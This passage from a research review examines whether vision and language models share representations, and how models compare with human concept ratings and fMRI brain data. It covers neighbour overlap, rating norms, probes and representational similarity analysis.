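| laughing child | crying child, mourner | crying child, mourner | 2 of 2 |
| mourner | crying child, laughing child | crying child, church pew | 1 of 2 |
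| wooden chair | church pew, laughing child | church pew, crying child | 1 of 2 |
| church pew | wooden chair, mourner | mourner, crying child | 1 of 2 |

The overlap is 7/10, or 0.70. Two unrelated models would score 0.50 on average, because each picks two neighbours from only four candidates. In general, the chance level for k neighbours and n items is k/(n − 1).

Huh and colleagues measured the overlap between models' ten nearest neighbours for 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia, where chance overlap is about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher overlap with vision models. The highest score was 0.16, meaning that the best pair shared an average of 1.6 of every ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

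*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the alignment is spurious correlation. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) had already tested a statistical version of this concern. Some similarity measures give positive scores to unrelated models when vectors have many dimensions and there are few items. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures many times and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones.

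The correction removed much of the trend in measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. The correlation between the language model's ability and its score fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one such measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours without agreeing on how far apart those items are.

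### Larger sets of pictures

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, asked whether vision and language models still share nearest neighbours when there are more candidates. In a small set, a picture of a laughing child may be among the nearest neighbours of a picture of a crying child only because nothing closer is available. Among millions of candidates, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a child with her head at the same angle, while the language model's might be a caption about another child who had lost a toy.

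With 1,024 candidates, the vision and language models shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours, and their single nearest neighbour matched 5.8% of the time. With 15 million candidates, these figures fell to 0.8% and 0.1%, which is still far above chance. The test also gets harder as the set grows, so Koepke and colleagues ran it on pairs of language models and pairs of vision models for comparison. The overlap within these pairs fell by half at most, over a range of set sizes in which the overlap between vision and language models fell about fiftyfold. More detailed captions raised the scores but didn't prevent the fall.

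The overlap held steady when the researchers increased the neighbourhood size with the set, so that it always included the nearest 1% of items. Both kinds of model therefore sort pictures and captions into similar broad neighbourhoods. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Huh and colleagues had measured broad neighbourhoods too, as had Gröger and colleagues.

Sound and video gave similar results in a smaller test with 100,000 clips of each. Stronger language models overlapped slightly more with the video model but no more with the audio model. Koepke and colleagues suspect that the sounds' short captions may explain the audio result.

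### Stronger language models

If language models are converging with vision models, the newest ones should have the highest overlap. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pictures. When they ranked the models by knowledge and reasoning tests, the overlap levelled off among recent models. When they ranked them by word prediction or everyday common sense, the upward trend partly continued. With a million candidates and ten neighbours, stronger models did not show clearly higher overlap.

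The captions explain part of this. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) describes the Wikipedia captions as short and noisy, and compares them with DOCCI, a set of pictures with long, human-written descriptions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between overlap with a vision model and scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for DOCCI. Cutting the DOCCI descriptions to a tenth of their length still left a correlation of 0.59, so clean, informative wording probably matters more than length. The overlap also rose with scores on science questions, but not significantly with scores on arithmetic problems.

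These tests again used ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures. Stronger language models seem to match vision models better on broad neighbourhoods, provided the captions describe the pictures well. There is no comparable evidence for finer distinctions.

### Coarse and fine agreement

Koepke and colleagues tested which distinctions vision and language models share, using photographs from ImageNet, which are sorted into 1,000 classes, and generated descriptions of up to 500 words. Agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of the agreement between vision models with CKA, a measure that depends mostly on the few directions along which items vary most. It was only 51–58% with representational similarity analysis, which ranks every pair of pictures by similarity.

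They then kept only the strongest directions in each model and added the others back step by step. The rank correlation between the vision and language models peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. Pairs of vision models still agreed with each other when the later directions were included, as did pairs of language models, so these directions reflect each kind of model's own consistent way of ordering the details rather than noise.

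Two results make the split between coarse and fine structure less clear. Within single classes, where only fine differences remain, agreement between text and vision models reached 77–85% of the level between vision models. The proportion was about the same for the classes' average positions, where agreement was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* also found that neighbour overlap on the Wikipedia set depends on a subspace of roughly 100 dimensions, so the models share more than three broad contrasts.

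Richer captions narrow the gap between vision and language models but don't close it. In a preliminary test, Huh and colleagues found that denser captions raised the overlap, which fits their idea that shared information limits how far the models can agree. Koepke and colleagues extended the test with longer descriptions of the Wikipedia pictures. The rank correlation between vision and language models rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and levelled off at about 250 words, while pairs of language models reading the same descriptions agreed at 0.92 to 0.99. Koepke's team infers that the two kinds of model organise the information differently, so adding more of it doesn't make them match.

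That inference is plausible, but the test doesn't rule out missing information. Another AI model, Gemini, wrote the descriptions and may have left out the same kinds of detail at every length. The method also averages the vectors of all the words in a description, which could blur a small but important detail in a long one.

### Scores for comparison

A score of 0.3 is hard to interpret on its own, so *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* compares separately trained models with three kinds of baseline: untrained networks with random weights, models trained to match images with text, and pairs of models of the same modality. On DOCCI and COCO, another set of captioned photographs, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for pairs of the same modality.

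CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learned to match images with text, scored lower than the separately trained models. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a newer model trained for the same kind of matching, scored higher. CLIP's result shows that a system can match pictures with captions well without having especially similar neighbourhoods in its image and text encoders. The models also differ in size and training data, so CLIP's lower score doesn't show that joint training makes the encoders less alike. CLIP's text encoder accepts only 77 tokens, so the researchers had to split longer captions and average the results.

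### Many captions for one picture

Neighbour overlap works best when every picture has exactly one caption. When Koepke and colleagues added generated pictures until each caption had 12, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.119 to 0.012, although measures of the whole arrangement of items barely changed. The extra pictures had taken up places among the nearest neighbours in the vision model, with no matching change in the language model.

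*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) avoided this problem by fitting a linear map that predicts one model's vectors from the other's, and found more support for convergence. The study used 1,000 prompts, each with two generated images, one of which people had preferred. For every pair of models, the preferred images matched the prompts better than the rejected ones. This suggests that separately trained models share some of the finer distinctions that people make, although people may also have rejected some images because they were distorted or missing something from the prompt.

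Averaging the vectors of several captions for one picture improved the match between the text and image models, with gains up to about ten captions. Averaging several pictures for one caption helped up to about seven. Neither helped when the researchers shuffled the pairings, so the benefit came from shared content. This is evidence of a common core of meaning, according to He and colleagues. But averaging removes the details specific to each picture, so the result is equally consistent with models that share the gist but differ on details.

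Their edits to the pictures and captions support both views. Turning pictures grey made no notable difference, but removing the objects or the background weakened the match, so the models share content and not just surface appearance. Scrambling the words of a caption made the language model's vectors much harder to predict from the picture, but it didn't make the picture's vectors harder to predict from the caption. Scrambling removes information such as who is comforting whom, so the link from text to pictures probably depends mostly on which things are present.

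A linear map can also stretch some directions and discard others, so it can succeed even when two models arrange things differently. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) used a stricter method that only rotates or reflects each model's space, which preserves the distances within it. After this alignment, the similarity between images and texts closely tracked human judgments, and the aligned models performed nearly as well as models trained on matching pairs. The alignment had to be learned from examples, but it could hardly have worked unless the models already shared a good deal of structure.

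### Redundant images or missing detail

These results could mean that images are largely redundant. Text-only models already capture roughly how concepts relate to one another, and a concept like distress may require little more than being close to grief and fear, far from relief, and linked to the right causes and consequences.

The other interpretation is that images would supply the missing detail. A text-only model might place distress near grief but miss the slight differences in a face that separate distress from tiredness. The low overlap in large sets is strong evidence against the claim that a model can learn everything an image model learns from text alone. But much of the missing detail could be irrelevant to concepts. A vision model may group crying children by pose or lighting, and a language model doesn't need those groupings to understand crying.

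Huh and colleagues argue that if text and images lead to the same representation, images should help a language model reach it, and the best language model should train on both. The main benefit of paired data might then be that the model needs fewer examples. On this view, multimodal training would help models learn the same concepts faster rather than learn richer ones.

The comparisons can't decide between these readings, because they don't measure how adding images to a language model's training changes it. A difference between a vision model and a language model shows what images might contribute, but a multimodal model may never learn it, especially if its loss rewards only the details that captions mention. Agreement doesn't prove that images would add nothing, since neighbour overlap can miss information that a probe could read out. The tests also use captions of photographs, which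 mostly describe visible things, so they provide little evidence about how a model represents the word "distress" in a sentence with no picture. To measure the effect of multimodal training on that word, researchers need matched pairs of models that differ only in whether their training included images.

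## Comparing models with human ratings of concepts

Vision and language models can match each other but still differ from people. Psychologists have collected ratings of thousands of words, many of them abstract, so researchers can test a model's concepts by asking it for the same ratings. The model is given only the word, so a multimodal model has no picture to use.

### Thousands of words on eighteen scales

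In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared four models with people on about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from the Glasgow and Lancaster norms. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated words on scales that included valence (how good or bad), arousal (how exciting or calming), dominance (how much control the word makes you feel), concreteness and imageability (how easy the meaning is to imagine). For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience a word's meaning through each of six senses, including interoception (awareness of sensations inside the body, such as hunger), and through actions of five parts of the body.

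Xu and colleagues call the seven Glasgow features they used "non-sensorimotor" because the questions don't name a sense or a body part. They accept that some of these features, such as arousal, may still involve the body.

Each model received nearly the same instructions as the human raters, followed by a list of words. When the researchers asked how strongly the model experienced a word through a given sense, they got the reply that it had no body, so they asked about "human beings" instead. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were the text-only models, and GPT-4 and Gemini were the models with visual training.

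For most non-sensorimotor features, the models' ratings had rank correlations above 0.5 with the average human ratings. Correlations were generally lower for sensory and motor features. Xu and colleagues also checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. They found no sign of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons for non-sensorimotor features, 4 of 24 for sensory features and 2 of 20 for motor features. Those six sensory and motor comparisons all involved GPT-4.

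Xu and colleagues then used representational similarity analysis, treating each word's ratings as a short vector. For the OpenAI models, agreement with people was only about 0.02 lower for sensory features than for non-sensorimotor ones, but about 0.21 lower for motor features. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both. They suggest that people seldom write about the movements that go with a word, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. The pattern barely changed when they controlled for how concrete the words were.

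### Ratings of emotion

Valence, dominance and arousal are the scales closest to a concept like distress. The table shows how well the OpenAI models' ratings correlated with the Glasgow norms on these scales, with concreteness for comparison. The last column shows how well the Glasgow norms correlated with another set of human norms for the same feature, which gives a rough upper limit for the models' correlations.

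| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Other human norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Dominance | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Arousal | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

On all three emotional scales, GPT-3.5's ratings already matched the Glasgow norms about as closely as the other human norms did, so visual training could produce little further improvement there. The Google models scored somewhat lower on valence, at 0.78 for PaLM and 0.87 for Gemini.

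The valence results are more robust than the arousal results. When Xu and colleagues tested the OpenAI models against the other norms, the valence scores stayed at 0.83 and 0.88, but the arousal scores fell to 0.47 and 0.43. Gemini's arousal score fell from 0.66 to 0.15.

On valence, all four models agreed with individual people better than people agreed with one another. This doesn't mean that the models understand good and bad better than people do, because a model that had learned the average opinion from text would also agree with individuals better than a typical human rater does. Suppose each person's ratings combine a shared view with a personal deviation that varies just as much. Two people's ratings then correlate at 0.50, but the shared view correlates with each person's ratings at 1/√2, or 0.71.

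Interoception is the scale closest to the bodily side of distress. On this scale, GPT-3.5's agreement with people was 1.84 standard deviations below the human level, while GPT-4's was only 0.11 below. Training on images probably doesn't explain GPT-4's smaller gap, because Gemini was also trained on images and was 4.06 below, further than PaLM (3.46).

### Whether images explain GPT-4's gains

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than visual training, as do Gemini and PaLM. GPT-4 is newer and probably larger than GPT-3.5, and OpenAI has published little about the data behind either model. It is also uncertain which models had visual training. Xu and colleagues relied on OpenAI's technical report when they classed GPT-4 as trained on text and images, whereas Hauptman and colleagues described the GPT-4 in their study of blind adults as text-only.

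Xu and colleagues couldn't remove these differences, so they looked for a pattern that images should produce and a general improvement should not. If images matter, GPT-4 should gain most on features related to sight. They measured this relation by correlating people's ratings on each feature with their ratings of how visual the words are, ignoring the sign. They then calculated GPT-4's gain on feature k as

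$$\Delta_k = \operatorname{artanh}\left(r_k^{\text{GPT-4}}\right) - \operatorname{artanh}\left(r_k^{\text{GPT-3.5}}\right)$$

where r_k is a model's correlation with the human ratings. The artanh function, known in this use as Fisher's transformation, gives more weight to differences between high correlations. By this formula, GPT-4 gained 0.77 on concreteness, 0.19 on valence and nothing on arousal. Concreteness is strongly related to sight (0.62), so this fits the prediction.

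Across all 18 features, the relation to sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), covered only the OpenAI models, so the Google models were a new test of the idea, and their results gave it weaker support.

The pattern counts against the simplest objection, that GPT-4 is better at everything to the same degree. But GPT-3.5 was already near the human level on the emotional scales, so GPT-4 had little room to improve on those and much more room on concreteness. Any better model might have shown a similar pattern, even without training on images.

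GPT-4's improvement on taste is also hard to explain by images. People's ratings of how strongly they experience a word's meaning through taste are almost unrelated to how visual it is (0.01). In the comparison with individual people, GPT-3.5 fell short of human agreement on taste by 2.79 standard deviations and GPT-4 by only 0.05, the largest improvement on any feature. This doesn't refute the regression, which used averaged ratings, but something other than images must have helped GPT-4 a good deal.

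Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3 performed comparably to GPT-4. They say this supports their conclusion that language models capture emotion and similar features well but struggle with sensory and motor ones. But DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model. If it can match GPT-4, a model doesn't need visual training to agree with human ratings as closely as GPT-4 does. However, DeepSeek-V3 is newer and may have learned from text that other models wrote.

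Repeating the test with different norms makes it less likely that the results depend on one particular prompt. Xu and colleagues also considered whether the human feedback that models receive after their initial training might pass on sensory knowledge. They think its effect is small, because the training method penalises large departures from the original model. These controls don't make the models comparable in size, date or text, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the companies' secrecy makes it hard to isolate the effect of visual training.

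In their commentary *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) nevertheless interpret the results as showing that visual input enriches knowledge beyond what language provides. They propose extending the approach to hearing and smell, which could make the case much stronger. If training on sounds improved mainly the auditory ratings and training on images mainly the visual ones, a general difference in quality would be a poor explanation for both.

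### Training a model on the ratings

A model can also improve its sensory ratings without new images. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images. Before fine-tuning, its ratings of how strongly words relate to vision had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings, so visual training doesn't guarantee human-like answers, even about vision.

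Wu and colleagues then trained the model further, or fine-tuned it, on human ratings of English words. On an evaluation set of 1,572 words, agreement between the model's arrangement of the words and the human one rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but agreement on motor features also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345.

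The gains across languages and from sensory to movement ratings suggest that the model did more than memorize answers. But fine-tuning it on sensory information in a question-and-answer format improved its ratings very little. So the versions that improved may have learned, at least in part, how people use a rating scale.

Wu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganised the model's representations, because the words it rated best beforehand were generally not the ones it rated best afterwards. But their evidence is the ratings, which could also change if the model learned to express what it already knew. Low sensory scores like those in Xu and colleagues' study may therefore partly reflect models' difficulty in answering an unusual question.

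### Reading features from vectors

Probes work directly on a model's vectors, so they avoid the problem of how the model uses a rating scale. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) used probes to compare models trained on text, on images, or on both. They tested 1,854 objects and 278 features that people had listed for such objects, such as "is green", "has four legs" and "tastes good". People leave out many true features when they make these lists, so the researchers had GPT-4o fill in the gaps.

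For the image models, each object's vector was the average over several photographs. For the main language models, it was the average over ten sentences containing the object's name. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each feature and tested it on objects it hadn't seen. They scored it with F1, which combines precision P (the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right) with recall R (the share of true cases it finds):

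$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Finally, Oneata and colleagues subtracted the score expected from guessing. This lowered the average for Gemma, here a text-only model with two billion parameters, from 61.2 to 49.8. They ran a second test with 155 objects that people had rated on 65 aspects of experience, such as brightness, pain and anger.

| Model | Training data | Score on listed features (higher is better) | Error on experience ratings (lower is better) |
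|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP image encoder | Images with text | 50.1 | 0.71 |
| Gemma | Text | 49.8 | 0.67 |
| CLIP image encoder | Images with text | 48.4 | 0.74 |
| Swin-V2 | Images | 47.0 | 0.74 |
| DeBERTa v3 | Text | 45.5 | 0.68 |
| CLIP text encoder | Text with images | 43.0 | 0.81 |
| Untrained SigLIP | None | 15.4 | 1.43 |

The best jointly trained model and the best text-only model covered the listed features almost equally well, and the text-only models did slightly better on the experience ratings. Swin-V2, which learned from images without words or labels, was not far behind. It did well even on features that seem to depend on text, such as what an object is for.

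Learning from captions seems to have helped image encoders, since SigLIP and CLIP beat Swin-V2 on the listed features. For concepts of words, the most relevant row is CLIP's text encoder, which scored below both text-only language models. This isn't a fair test of multimodal training, because CLIP's text encoder learned from captions rather than ordinary prose and had a different task. Still, the result gives no sign that pairing text with images added features to the model's concepts of words.

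The probes may also have relied on shortcuts. A probe for "tastes good" can score well by recognising food, even if the vectors contain no information about taste. Oneata and colleagues found that most models did better on features that largely coincide with a single category, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6. Probes on both Swin-V2 and CLIP's image encoder predicted that a tablecloth has four legs, probably because photographs of tablecloths also show tables.

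Anger was the easiest experience rating to predict for most models. Sadness and disgust were also fairly easy, while happiness and pleasantness were harder. We can learn little about emotion concepts from this, because all the items were objects. If people rate most objects as having almost nothing to do with anger, a probe can get a low error by predicting a low number every time.

### Choosing the odd one out

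Lists and rating scales limit people to features that somebody has thought to name, but the odd-one-out task does not. In the version that *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes, people see photographs of three objects and choose the one least like the other two. The third object affects which similarity between the other two matters. Tomato and milk go together as food when the third object is a table, but when it is wine, people may pair milk with wine because both are drinks.

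One way to get a model's answer is to compare its vectors for the three objects, as in *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). The two most similar vectors form a pair, and the remaining object is the odd one out. For example, if the similarity is 0.5 for tomato and milk, 0.3 for milk and table, and 0.2 for tomato and table, the table is the odd one out. If wine replaces the table and has a similarity of 0.6 to milk and 0.4 to tomato, the tomato becomes the odd one out. Guessing would match the human choice a third of the time. The human data now contain 4.7 million judgments of 1,854 objects by 12,340 people.

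In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2025) collected judgments of this kind from language models with and without visual training. They derived 66 dimensions from the models' choices. According to a Xinhua news report (2025), the multimodal models' choices were more consistent with human choices than the other models' choices were.

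A text-only model has to work from the names or descriptions of objects, while a multimodal model can use photographs. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), for example, prompts a multimodal model with three images and an instruction to ignore the backgrounds. If two of the objects are round and red and the third is long and grey, the images give the model visual information that the names may not. A multimodal model's advantage could therefore come entirely from the input rather than from richer concepts. The task in this paper also covers only objects, although researchers have since adapted it to emotions.

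### Features that a sentence implies

Readers often infer how something looks without being asked. After reading that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky, people recognise a picture of an eagle faster if its wings are spread than if they are folded. In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024) tested whether models make similar inferences about shape, colour, orientation, size and loudness. The main multimodal model they tested was ImageBind, which is built on CLIP.

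The first test was whether ImageBind placed each sentence closer to the matching picture or sound than to the mismatched one. It did so for shape and colour, though many of the differences were only about 0.01. It showed no effect for orientation, size or loudness. The loudness items included a baby crying in the crib next to you and one crying in a day-care centre down the hall.

The second experiment used only sentences, comparing, for example, the one about the eagle in the sky with one stating that its wings were outstretched. ImageBind placed matching sentences closer together than mismatched ones, both overall and when the implied feature was shape. GPT-2, a text-only model of similar size, showed no effect for any feature. Jones and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that learning from images makes a text encoder more sensitive to implied features.

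Both models received only words as input, so the result suggests a real effect of training, but the evidence is weak. The difference between ImageBind and GPT-2 was not itself statistically significant (p = 0.20). The models also had different training tasks. GPT-2 learned to predict the next word, while ImageBind's text encoder learned to sum up a whole caption in one vector, which may make it better at comparing sentences. Jones and colleagues partly addressed this by testing BERT, whose training included a task on whole sentences, and found no effect either. GPT-2 and BERT are also much older and smaller than current text-only models.

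ImageBind could match pictures with explicit statements of orientation, such as "the nail was horizontal". It failed when the sentence only implied the orientation, as in hammering a nail into a wall. Its image encoder captured orientation well, but the model didn't infer the right orientation from the text.

Jones and colleagues also compared the models with human reaction times from earlier experiments, in which mismatched pictures slowed people down by about 47 milliseconds. ImageBind's similarity scores helped predict reaction times for shape, while GPT-2's did not. Neither model accounted for the whole slowdown. ViLT, which processes words and images in the same network, predicted reaction times for shape better than CLIP did, despite training on about a hundredth as many image-text pairs. But BridgeTower, which also lets words and images interact during processing, did worse than CLIP,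 so closer interaction between the two doesn't reliably make a model more human-like.

### Adding images and feelings to word vectors

Before large language models became common, researchers added non-linguistic information to word vectors to test whether it improved them. In *Visual and Affective Multimodal Models of Word Meaning in Language and Mind*, De Deyne, Navarro and colleagues (2021) added either visual features or affective ones (valence and arousal) and tested how well the vectors predicted people's judgments of which words are most alike. The study covered abstract and concrete words, and each addition improved predictions over language alone.

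The benefit was greatest for closely related concepts such as roses, tulips and daffodils. Earlier tests had often used broader comparisons, such as apples with trees, which models can learn well from text. This pattern fits the finding that vision and language models share broad groupings but differ on details, and suggests that at least some of those details matter to people.

De Deyne and colleagues also built vectors from word associations, the words people think of when they read another word. The extra features helped these vectors less than they helped vectors built from text, probably because people already draw on what they have seen and felt when they produce associations.

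For abstract words, the study was partly a test of the theory that such words depend on feeling. The results support that theory, but they don't show that images, which are only indirect evidence of feeling, would have the same benefit. GPT-3.5's high score on valence shows that later text-only models can learn much of this information from text, though a model can state a word's valence even if its internal arrangement of words doesn't reflect it.

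### What agreement with people measures

A model's agreement with human norms is limited evidence of how much perceptual information it has. Lancaster ratings record how strongly people experience a concept through each sense, but not what they perceive. A model can match the rating for how strongly people experience distress through hearing without having any information about how a strained voice differs from a calm one. Features such as "is green" come closer to describing what people perceive, but the feature lists Oneata and colleagues used cover only objects.

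The evidence about fit is better, since several of these studies compare how people and models arrange whole sets of words or objects. But the arrangement depends on the features researchers choose. On the seven Glasgow scales, "distress" and "disgust" might receive similar ratings, because both are unpleasant, agitating and fairly abstract. A model could match people closely on all seven scales and still confuse a distressed person who needs comfort with a disgusted one who wants to get away from a bad smell.

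Ratings show even less about how a model uses a concept, because the researcher names the feature and asks for a judgment about it. In ordinary use, the model has to identify the relevant feature without being told. It might rate "distress" as very unpleasant, just as people do, and still respond cheerfully when a user writes that she hasn't slept since the phone call. The two abilities can be quite separate, since fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini to answer questions on a subject taught it little about giving ratings on the same subject. The tests of implied features come closer to measuring use because their sentences never name the feature. But they measure only whether two vectors are close, not whether the model would rely on that closeness when generating a response.

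## Comparing models with brain recordings

Unlike ratings, brain recordings don't depend on what people can report about a concept or how they use a rating scale. Most of these studies use functional MRI (fMRI), which measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each word a person reads produces a pattern across the voxels, and the same word produces a vector in the AI model. Researchers can compare the two with representational similarity analysis. They can also fit an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain responses from the AI model's internal state, and test it on material left out of the fitting.

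Brain scans are noisy and people's brains differ, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the highest score the data allow. One way to estimate it, used in *Deep learning reveals a neurocomputational mechanism predicting depression risk in adolescents*, is to correlate each participant's data with the average of the others' and take the mean of those correlations. If the correlations for three participants were 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, the estimated ceiling would be 0.30. A model that scored 0.23 would then reach about 77% of the ceiling, but only about 38% if the ceiling were 0.60.

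### Three studies with different answers

Bavaresco and Fernández (2025), in *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment*, found that text-only models matched brain activity better than multimodal ones. Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing*, reported the opposite. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, found no overall difference, but a small advantage for multimodal models on sentences with more visual content. (This is not the team that fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human ratings.)

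| | Bavaresco and Fernández | Bavaresco and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 36 | 16 | 50 for scans, 51 for eye tracking |
| Material | 320 single nouns | 180 words, in sentences or with pictures | 148 sentences from five science and technology articles |
| Brain areas | Network linked to word meaning | Left language network, visual network | Whole cortex |
| Multimodal models | MCSE, VisualBERT, CLAP | CLIP, ALIGN, VisualBERT, LXMERT, Idefics2, LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-VL, Idefics2 |
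| Text-only models | SimCSE, BERT | BERT, Mistral, Llama 3, GloVe | Qwen2, DeepSeek-LLM, Mistral |
| Method | Representational similarity analysis | Representational similarity analysis | Encoding models |
| Main result | Best text-only model 0.23, best multimodal model 0.19 | VisualBERT 0.10, BERT 0.02 (sentences, language network) | Multimodal minus text-only: −0.0006 to 0.0014 |

None of the three papers gives a noise ceiling, so their scores show which model did better on the same scans, but not how close any model came to the best possible result.

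### Single nouns and their experiential content

Bavaresco and Fernández compared models that all build on BERT. SimCSE is BERT with further contrastive training on a million Wikipedia sentences. MCSE had the same text training plus a CLIP-style loss on 83,000 captioned images, so the two differ mainly in the image training. VisualBERT started from BERT's weights and learned from images and text in a single network. CLAP learned to match captions with about 630,000 sound clips. Every model received the nouns in neutral sentences, such as "Someone mentioned the submarine", without images or sounds.

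The researchers also compared the models with human ratings of each noun on 48 aspects of experience, including vision, hand action and unpleasantness. The table shows how closely the similarities between nouns in each model matched those in the ratings and in the scans. The table includes CLIP's text encoder, which the researchers tested as an extra.

| Source of similarities | Match with experiential ratings | Match with brain activity |
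|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | – | 0.27 |
| BERT | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| SimCSE | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| MCSE | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| CLIP text encoder | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| VisualBERT | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| CLAP | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Both multimodal models that learned from images had less experiential content than their text-only counterparts and carried no additional information about brain activity. When the researchers removed the part of MCSE's similarities that SimCSE's could predict, the remainder had a correlation of 0.00 with the scans. The result was the same for VisualBERT after they removed what it shared with BERT.

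To test whether the multimodal models might have done badly because they were trained on captions, Bavaresco and Fernández put the nouns into caption-like sentences, such as one about a food on a restaurant table. All the models then matched the brain scans better, but the text-only models still matched them better than the multimodal models did.

The kind of noun made more difference. Half the nouns named objects and half named events, including negative events such as earthquakes. For objects, BERT and VisualBERT did not differ significantly, and SimCSE's lead over MCSE was small. For events, the text-only models, BERT and SimCSE, were clearly ahead. Bavaresco and Fernández suggest that captions may have shifted MCSE's word meanings towards the concrete, which would fit this pattern. If so, MCSE might also represent a concept like distress less well, although none of the study's eight noun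 categories covered emotions.

CLAP's score is weak evidence about the value of sound. In its further training, the model only matched captions with sounds, with no task on ordinary text to preserve what BERT had learned, so it may have lost much of its knowledge of words.

### Words with sentences or pictures

Bavaresco and colleagues used brain scans of people who saw each word in six sentences and, separately, with six pictures. The words included "pain", "sad" and "kindness" as well as "table" and "bird". This table gives the multimodal model's score first and its text-only counterpart's second.

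| Models | Sentences, language network | Sentences, visual network | Pictures, language network | Pictures, visual network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT / BERT | 0.10 / 0.02 | 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.33 / 0.11 | 0.48 / 0.08 |
| LXMERT / BERT | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.08 / 0.03 | 0.33 / 0.11 | 0.29 / 0.08 |
| Idefics2 / Mistral | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.07 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.05 |
| LLaVA-NeXT / Llama 3 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.18 / −0.05 | 0.17 / 0.08 |

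In the sentence test, the models received no pictures, except LXMERT, which needs an image to run and was given random noise. Only VisualBERT and LXMERT clearly beat their counterparts, while Idefics2, LLaVA-NeXT and ALIGN did not, although the paper's abstract reports an advantage for vision-language models in this test too. An earlier version of the study, *Modelling Multimodal Integration in Human Concept Processing with Vision-Language Models* (2024), also covered the language network in the right hemisphere, where Idefics2 and the text-only Mistral tied for the highest score, at 0.08.

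The differences were much larger in the picture test partly because the vision-language models received the pictures, while the text-only models received only the word. Unequal input also affects other work with multimodal material. For example, *Uncovering Brain-Like Hierarchical Patterns in Vision-Language Models through fMRI-Based Neural Encoding* (2025) reports that vision-language models predicted brain activity better than single-modality models.

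Bavaresco and colleagues therefore repeated the picture test with the word alone. Scores dropped sharply for CLIP, ALIGN, VisualBERT and LLaVA-NeXT but hardly changed for LXMERT and Idefics2. LXMERT, VisualBERT and Idefics2 still beat their text-only counterparts, but ALIGN fell below BERT, and LLaVA-NeXT fell below Llama 3 in the visual network.

This is better evidence of a training effect, but a single word is an unusual input for a model that writes text. Mistral's scores on single words were mostly negative. When Mistral and Idefics2 read whole sentences, Idefics2's lead nearly disappeared, so the lead may have more to do with how the models handle single words than with their concepts. LXMERT is also hard to compare with BERT, because it learned language from scratch instead of starting with BERT's weights, so the two models differ in more than training on images.

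The researchers also removed what each multimodal model shared with its text-only counterpart, as in the study of nouns. VisualBERT's match with the scans in the sentence test did not fall significantly, which they took as evidence that it came from multimodal training. But if the text-only model barely matches the scans, removing it can hardly make a difference. Let M be the multimodal model, T the text-only model and B the brain. The correlation that remains is approximately

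$$r_{\text{remaining}} = \frac{r_{MB} - r_{MT}\,r_{TB}}{\sqrt{1-r_{MT}^2}}$$

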